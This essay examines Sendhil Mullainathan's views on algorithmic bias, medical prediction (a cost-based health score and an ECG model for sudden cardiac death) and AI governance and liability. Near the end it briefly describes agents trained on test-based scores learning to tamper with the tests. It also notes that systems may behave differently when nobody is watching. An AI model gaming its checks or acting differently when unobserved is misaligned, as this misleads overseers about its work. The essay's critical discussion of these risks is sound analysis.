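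He illustrated this with a story from his childhood. Soon after his family arrived in Los Angeles, they had their portrait taken at Sears, and their faces came out almost invisible because the equipment was set up for white skin. He argued that it is much easier to fix such a camera than a photographer who doesn't see dark-skinned people.

The health score is good evidence that the technical repair can be simple. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, without changing the rest of the algorithm. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

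But this was a trial on stored records. In his lecture Mullainathan said the fix was already "being scaled", but the paper, published seven months later, described a wider rollout as a goal. The 84% is a reduction in a statistical gap, and does not show how many more Black patients got a nurse or whether their health improved.

Mullainathan took the manufacturer's cooperation as a sign that it had chosen cost through misunderstanding, not greed. That is plausible, since even health researchers often say "health" when their tables show dollars. But a company facing bad publicity has other reasons to cooperate. Cost was also the industry's standard prediction target, and the programmes exist partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged that other developers might respond differently.

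The column also makes finding the bias sound easier than it was. Most large commercial algorithms are proprietary, their paper explains, so outsiders usually have to guess how they work. These researchers had rare access to the inputs, the scores and the patients' later health. Fortune (2019) reported that a team including the computer scientist Manish Raghavan had to rely on publicly available material to study 19 vendors of hiring software. The same article called Mullainathan's view too simple in practice. In Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019), Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms, also complained that citizens "have no power to even examine" these systems.

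Mullainathan argued in the column that algorithms can reduce discrimination only with "proper regulation", which the United States did not have. He wanted companies to store the data used to build and test an algorithm, much as financial firms already keep records. He also wanted a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine that data. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan likewise argued that algorithms could be a force for equity if the right safeguards were in place.

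By 2022 Mullainathan put less emphasis on regulators, at least in medicine. Asked how to test medical algorithms before doctors use them, he said that existing rules were strict and resembled those for clinical trials, and that rejecting a bad product at the end was "way too late". He thought the bigger problem was poor public understanding, which left people unable to tell thoughtful work from hype. This view is hard to reconcile with the case of the health score, which health systems had been using on a huge scale before outside researchers found the fault.

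Some organisations did come forward. Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay* reports that New York State began investigating a major health system over the algorithm, and that Mullainathan's centre set up an initiative in November 2019 to help others check theirs. Its director said it hardly needed to advertise. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) worked with dozens of organisations and wrote in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that biased algorithms were in use throughout the health care system. They advised organisations to list all their algorithms, screen them for bias, retrain or suspend the faulty ones, and set up permanent oversight. The demand shows that many organisations want to repair their algorithms, but those that asked for help were the most likely to want this.

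### When records of illness are biased too

An algorithm that predicts illness instead of cost can still be biased, because medical records show only diagnosed illnesses, and a diagnosis requires seeing a doctor. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) cites an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), a model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated diabetes risk in every group, but most severely among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

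The health study is open to the same objection. Its Black patients had more chronic illnesses on record than its White patients but fewer outpatient visits, so they probably also had more undiagnosed illness. If so, the true gap in health was larger than 26.3%, and an algorithm trained to predict recorded illnesses would still rank Black patients too low. The 84% reduction would not reveal this, because it was also measured by recorded illnesses.

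*Designing Equitable Algorithms* describes one way to reduce the problem, which is to use a blood test given to everyone in the data, whether or not a doctor had diagnosed them. If no such test exists, researchers can correct the predictions using outside estimates of how many cases go undiagnosed in each group.

Another approach is to remove some of the inputs. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reanalysed data released with the health study and found that leaving out some predictors can make a score trained on cost both more accurate about medical need and fairer. For example, if George lives far from the hospital, distance may help the algorithm predict that he will spend little, but it does not indicate how ill he is, so including it can push his score further from his medical needs.

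These methods support Mullainathan's view that bias can be repaired, but they all require information that isn't in the original dataset. Someone has to pay for the blood test or know which inputs reflect access to care.

### Benjamin's reply and the ten-year prediction

The Princeton sociologist Ruha Benjamin replied to the health study in the same issue of *Science*, in *Assessing risk, automating racism*. She praised the researchers for showing exactly how the bias arose, but thought their language hid its cause. They had written that "something about the interactions" between Black patients and the health system reduces care. Benjamin called this racism, and argued that Black patients do not "cost less, so much as they are valued less." If institutions valued them equally, the original cost score might have worked for everyone. She wanted tools that assess how institutions put people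 at risk, instead of only scoring individuals.

Benjamin is right that a new label does not remove the cause. It could send more Black patients to a care coordinator, but it would not stop a hospital from giving them less care. Mullainathan's column concedes that better algorithms "won't resolve the deep, structural bias" in American society. According to CASW's *Racism is no glitch, Benjamin tells science writers*, Benjamin later said that technologies can be improved but are not the ultimate solution. Both therefore accept repairs and their limits, and mostly disagree about what deserves attention first.

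Other critics question whether some algorithms should exist at all. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane told Axios that bias "is not a problem we can solve with maths", and that developers should first ask whether a tool is necessary. In a 2020 *Nature* essay, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus warn that an algorithmic fix can "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". Their example is predictive policing, where a more accurate model would leave most of the ethical concerns unresolved. The objection is weaker for care coordination. The programme has limited places, so if it abandoned the score, it would have to choose patients by another method, which might also be biased.

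In the 2019 interview, Mullainathan predicted that researchers would teach people who build algorithms enough about bias that the technical side of the problem would fade, and "in 10 years what we'll be left with is intention." People who wanted to promote equity could then do so, while people who wanted the opposite could do more harm than they could without algorithms.

His own best example suggests that this division is too simple. The manufacturer apparently meant no harm and knew how to build an accurate model, yet it chose a label that was cheap, standard in its industry and suited to customers who wanted to save money. Teaching builders about label bias would help in such cases, but a health system would still have to be willing to pay for better data and accept a score that is worse at finding its most expensive patients.

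## 2021 to 2026: From prediction tools to general AI

In July 2021 Mullainathan explained to Levitt why machines "aren't competition for human intelligence", according to the episode notes for Freakonomics Radio's *Sendhil Mullainathan Explains How to Generate an Idea a Minute (Part 2)*. The notes don't give his reasons, but his 2022 talk at Chicago Booth shows how limited he thought AI was. He said an algorithm that predicts one column of a spreadsheet from the others was not going to "get out of the box" and take over anyone's home. In the transcript that Hale published, he warned that people who spend their time thinking about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) are "going to get very distracted."

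Mullainathan was more interested in making expertise cheap. A good reading of an X-ray requires a highly paid specialist. He said an algorithm would soon read one for a poor patient in India better than the consensus of the world's five best radiologists. He thought people who worried about lost jobs were overlooking this gain. He also expected algorithms to do things no specialist could. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a paralysed French editor, had dictated a memoir at four blinks a letter. Algorithms can now turn electrical signals from the scalp into text, so someone like Bauby could type by thinking.

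In the same talk as his X-ray forecast, Mullainathan complained that American medical algorithms are trained mostly on data from patients in three states. That is a reason to doubt the forecast, because an algorithm that beats radiologists on those patients could do much worse in rural India.

### Predicting sudden cardiac death

His most ambitious medical example was the project with Obermeyer on sudden cardiac death, which kills about 300,000 Americans a year. Many of them had recently passed a check-up. An implanted defibrillator, which detects a lethal heart rhythm and stops it with a shock, could save some of them, but doctors don't know who needs one. (In the talk he called the device a pacemaker.)

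The results appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. The team matched more than 440,000 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity, to Swedish death certificates. The ECGs came from roughly 180,000 patients, fewer than half the 400,000 people Mullainathan had mentioned in 2022. The researchers trained a standard neural network, a program that finds its own patterns in raw data, to predict sudden cardiac death from a ten-second ECG. They tested it on data they had kept out of training, 119,541 ECGs from 35,885 patients under 80.

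Cardiologists now decide mainly by ultrasound, which shows how much blood the heart's left ventricle pumps with each beat. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk for Sudden Cardiac* (2026) gives the comparison:

| Group | Share of sample | Sudden cardiac deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| High risk according to the ECG model | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| Weak pumping on ultrasound | 1.9% | 4.6% |

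In a sample of 10,000, the model would pick out 220 cases, and about 15 of them would end in sudden cardiac death within a year. The ultrasound measure would pick out 190, with about nine such deaths. The model also finds different people, since 86.1% of its high-risk group were not known to have weak pumping. Some of them had never had the ultrasound, which makes the model's advantage look larger than it is. But even among patients whose ultrasound was normal, the model found a group with a death rate of 6.4%.

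The model rates a tracing that preceded a sudden cardiac death as riskier than one that did not about 87% of the time. The figure was 82% in an American health system, where the model had to predict dangerous heart rhythms instead of deaths, and 77% in a Taiwanese hospital registry. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk in Otherwise* (2026) describes these outside tests as still to come. That seems to be a mistake, because Obermeyer was already presenting results from Taiwan in 2024, according to the abstract in Stanford APARC's *(Machine) Learning About Sudden Cardiac Death*.

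In 2022 Mullainathan said that doctors could have implanted defibrillators and "saved all of these people's lives," but the study does not establish this. High-risk patients who already had defibrillators were 54.4% less likely to die suddenly than the model predicted, but their doctors had chosen them for the device, and they may have differed from other patients in ways that affected their survival. The researchers say randomised trials are needed to find out whether defibrillators help the people the model flags.

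Acting on a false alarm can harm a patient, and about 93 of every 100 people in the high-risk group would not die suddenly in the following year. Mullainathan called the defibrillator "almost costless" and thought a 3% risk was enough to justify it, but implanting one requires surgery and carries a risk of infection and unnecessary shocks. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist outside the team, said in Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose patients. Obermeyer also would not recommend a defibrillator based on the ECG alone. He suggests using the score to decide who needs further tests, and in the next phase clinicians will offer flagged patients a patch that monitors the heart continuously.

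The study also produced a clue that doctors can look for in ECGs themselves. The researchers built a second network that altered a low-risk patient's tracing step by step until the first network rated it as high-risk. Cardiologists already knew most of the changes, but one, a slight slurring of the wave in one of the standard ECG views, was new to the medical literature. Heart scans of some high-risk patients showed diffuse scarring that might explain it, though nobody has confirmed this with biopsies. The technique partly guards against the pen-mark problem because it shows experts what the model relies on.

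Ludwig and Mullainathan had used prediction to find overlooked patterns before. In a 2024 paper, they showed that an algorithm could predict North Carolina judges' bail decisions from defendants' mugshots. Defendants who looked well groomed, or had wider or rounder faces, were more likely to go free. Mullainathan told Simison that neither public defenders nor judges had noticed the connection.

### A technology of unknown shape

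By December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, Mullainathan had come to describe AI as a technology "whose shape we don't really understand". On the podcast Capitalisn't, he said the big mistake in governing it was to treat it like anything governments had regulated before. He was still optimistic, and said AI would make everyone better off "for sure" if people managed the risks.

Zingales suggested a precedent from 1942, when the physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first controlled nuclear chain reaction under the University of Chicago's football stadium without the city's knowledge. Mullainathan liked the comparison but thought AI was harder to govern. Enriching uranium is expensive, while training a language model was getting cheaper every year. A bomb also does its damage in one place, whereas AI has uses almost everywhere. A dictatorship, for example, could use it to read everything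 its citizens write and pick out people for the police to visit.

Mullainathan was unimpressed by work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. He thought the people doing it understated how hard the problem was and settled for "Band-Aids." In his view, developers were choosing values for a system that everyone would use, although people disagree about what those values should be. Most would agree that a chatbot should not use racist epithets, but they would soon disagree about other restrictions, and he found some of ChatGPT's refusals "just weird." He did not think making a company non-profit would help, because whoever ran the non-profit would then choose the values, whereas people at least agree on what profit is.

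This resembles his complaint that health is not a variable. "Socially good" isn't one either, and somebody has to decide what a system will aim for instead. But the argument covers only part of alignment, because even if everyone agreed on the aim, developers would still have to build a system that reliably pursued it, including when nobody was watching. Mullainathan said little about this. In the 2025 commentary, Zingales worried about an AI taking over its mission like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and admitted that hearing the interview again had left him "a little bit at a loss" about how to prevent it.

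Zingales also thought Mullainathan exaggerated the disagreement. He argued that almost everyone agrees Facebook should have considered the mental health of teenage girls and the persecution of minorities in Myanmar. Mullainathan asked whether Facebook should then ban photographs of very thin people in bikinis if good evidence linked them to eating disorders. He said no platform had found a way of moderating content that satisfies many people. Zingales replied that this was no excuse for ignoring the harm altogether, as he believed Facebook had.

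Zingales had the stronger argument in this exchange. A company can be unsure how much weight to give a harm and still know that the weight should not be zero. Mullainathan accepted that doing nothing was not an option, but thought that acting only where everyone agrees would not be enough.

### Liability and public votes

Mullainathan's main proposal was to regulate whoever uses an algorithm, not the algorithm itself. If a hospital's chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, he thought the patient should be able to sue for malpractice, just as they could if a nurse had given the same advice. The hospital would then think hard before adopting a system that makes things up.

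From that starting point, lawmakers would decide when to make exceptions through safe harbours, which are rules that protect someone from liability under stated conditions. Nobody would have one by default, but the government might grant one to encourage a useful experiment. His example was letting algorithms read X-rays for people who have no access to a doctor. The conditions would let officials see whether the algorithms did more harm than good.

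Liability discourages harm but doesn't determine what AI should be for. To decide that, Mullainathan wanted "experiments in governance." The public could help choose company board members, and different companies could represent different opinions. He was delighted when Zingales mentioned citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people deliberate on a policy. He suggested letting groups of citizens vote on particular design choices or alignment questions, and thought public utilities might be a good place to start.

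One advantage of the liability rule is that a court can apply it without understanding how the model works. But the user often understands the model no better than the court does. The hospitals that bought the health score could not easily have discovered that its choice of label was hurting Black patients. Making them liable might have pushed them to ask the manufacturer harder questions, but it could equally have discouraged them from using any such tools, including good ones.

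In Chicago Booth Review's 2025 reissue of the interview, Zingales supported the rule but saw that difficulty. He gave the example of a trucking company that might keep its human drivers even if self-driving lorries were safer, because it understood the risks the drivers posed. He was also wary of safe harbours. Section 230, a 1996 American law, shields websites from liability for much of what their users post, and he thought the country was still suffering from it.

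McLean objected that there may be nobody to sue for the worst harms, such as AI helping a foreign government infiltrate the United States or wiping out jobs across whole communities. Zingales answered that people could sue a company such as Facebook if its AI let the foreign government in, and that public agencies could test AI much as they crash-test cars. McLean thought AI had so many uses that testing it would take thousands of agencies.

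McLean is right, at least about jobs, because an employer that replaces its staff with software has usually broken no law. Mullainathan's rule suits harms that an identifiable user does to an identifiable person, so it works best in his medical example.

### Barriers to entry

Much of his argument about governance depended on a forecast that almost anyone would be able to build advanced AI. He called the market "a free-for-all" and said that even $50 million was not a large barrier. If that forecast is right, rules for OpenAI would not affect laboratories in China or engineers in Iran who download a model and adapt it.

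Zingales thought a few companies dominated AI. He asked why, if entry were easy, OpenAI had needed $13 billion from Microsoft and couldn't have just replaced the employees who threatened to leave with Altman. Mullainathan replied that the cost of matching what OpenAI had done a year earlier was falling fast. He suspected that open models, which anyone can download, were closer to ChatGPT than they seemed, because OpenAI did extra work to make its product look good to ordinary users. The leading companies also had a financial interest in seeming indispensable. He considered OpenAI's training data the best argument for Zingales's view.

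In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that its model matched OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost. In the reissue, Zingales said, "I think he was right, and I was wrong." McLean was less sure, saying DeepSeek might only have shown that followers can copy cheaply once others have paid for the discovery. She was also puzzled that the big technology companies had just announced AI budgets about twice as large as the market expected. Zingales suggested that leaders spend more when their rivals get closer.

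By late 2026 the largest of these companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres, and the best open models were some months behind the best closed ones. Mullainathan was right that any given level of ability would soon become cheap, but wrong about the frontier, where a handful of companies still lead. Regulators can therefore cover a dangerous new ability when it first appears through rules for those companies, but others will probably have it soon after.

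### What the spreadsheet account misses

The 2022 account still explains much about today's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running software. The language model inside an agent first learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it, which is a case of correlating Y with X. Developers then train it further by scoring its attempts at tasks, and the score is a proxy like any other. If the score depends on whether a program passes its tests, the agent may learn to tamper with the tests. Mullainathan recommends asking what the algorithm learned to aim for, which would expose that fault.

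But he also told his audience that an algorithm "is just learning to copy whatever's in the spreadsheet." An agent trained by trial and error is rewarded for results, so it can find methods that were not in anyone's data. Agents also send messages and change files, and each step alters the situation they face next, whereas a risk score has no effect until a judge or a nurse responds to it. This makes his liability rule harder to apply, because someone who gives an agent a routine instruction may not be able to foresee what it will do. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. Calling general AI a distraction was reasonable advice for a hospital buying an X-ray reader in 2022, but it was a poor prediction of how AI would develop over the next four years.

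### Tools that extend what people can do

In 2022 Mullainathan praised automation for spreading expertise, but in 2025 he told MIT that automating abilities people already have is "hard to get excited about" and that researchers should ask which human capacities they want to expand. In *Economics in the Age of Algorithms* (2025), he made a similar case to economists. He argued that because economics is about decisions, tools that change how people study and improve decisions should change economics itself.

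The Bike Shop at MIT is Mullainathan's attempt to build such tools. The image of a bicycle for the mind goes back to a 1973 magazine graphic that compared how efficiently different animals move and showed that a person on a bicycle was far more efficient than any of them.

One of its projects concerns mathematics students in India. "Teachers don't understand what students don't understand," his collaborator Ashesh Rambachan told Simison. The team is collecting thousands of homework examples and plans to use AI to find where students go wrong. Mullainathan calls the intended result a "cartography of confusion", which would help teachers see what a student has misunderstood.

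The label will again be the difficulty. Suppose two students write that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. One thinks you add fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, and the other copied a friend's answer. Their homework shows the same mistake, but only the first student needs the rule explained. The team was still gathering examples in late 2025, so the project cannot yet show whether the map helps anyone learn.

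His other idea is an aid that shows judges or doctors what they would normally decide in a case like the one in front of them. He sums it up as "average-you is better than you." A bad mood or a slow drive to work can affect a decision. The aid would prompt the person to ask why today's choice is different, and they might have a good reason.

Ludwig described an error that such an aid might catch. Judges who have just seen four high-risk defendants in a row tend to release the fifth, whatever that person's risk, much as a gambler expects black after a run of reds. An algorithm that predicts the judge's usual decision from the facts of the case alone would not be affected by the earlier cases.

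But the aid would learn from the judge's own past decisions, so it would also learn the judge's habitual mistakes. Let $b$ be a judge's average error in estimating risk and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the judge's estimates from day to day. Then

$$\text{average squared error} = b^2 + \sigma^2$$

Following the average removes the noise, $\sigma^2$, but does not change the squared bias, $b^2$. Suppose defendants with a certain record have a 20% chance of missing court. A judge puts it at 15% on good days and 45% on bad ones, which averages 30%. The average squared error is 325, and always using 30% would cut it to 100, but the judge would then overestimate the risk every time. On good days, the aid would replace the judge's 15% estimate with a less accurate one.

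Mullainathan himself raises this objection to training an automated umpire on human umpires' calls. It matters less here because the aid only prompts the judge to reconsider, and the judge still decides. The judge must then work out whether the departure reflects a bad mood or something important about the defendant. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied handled a similar choice badly.
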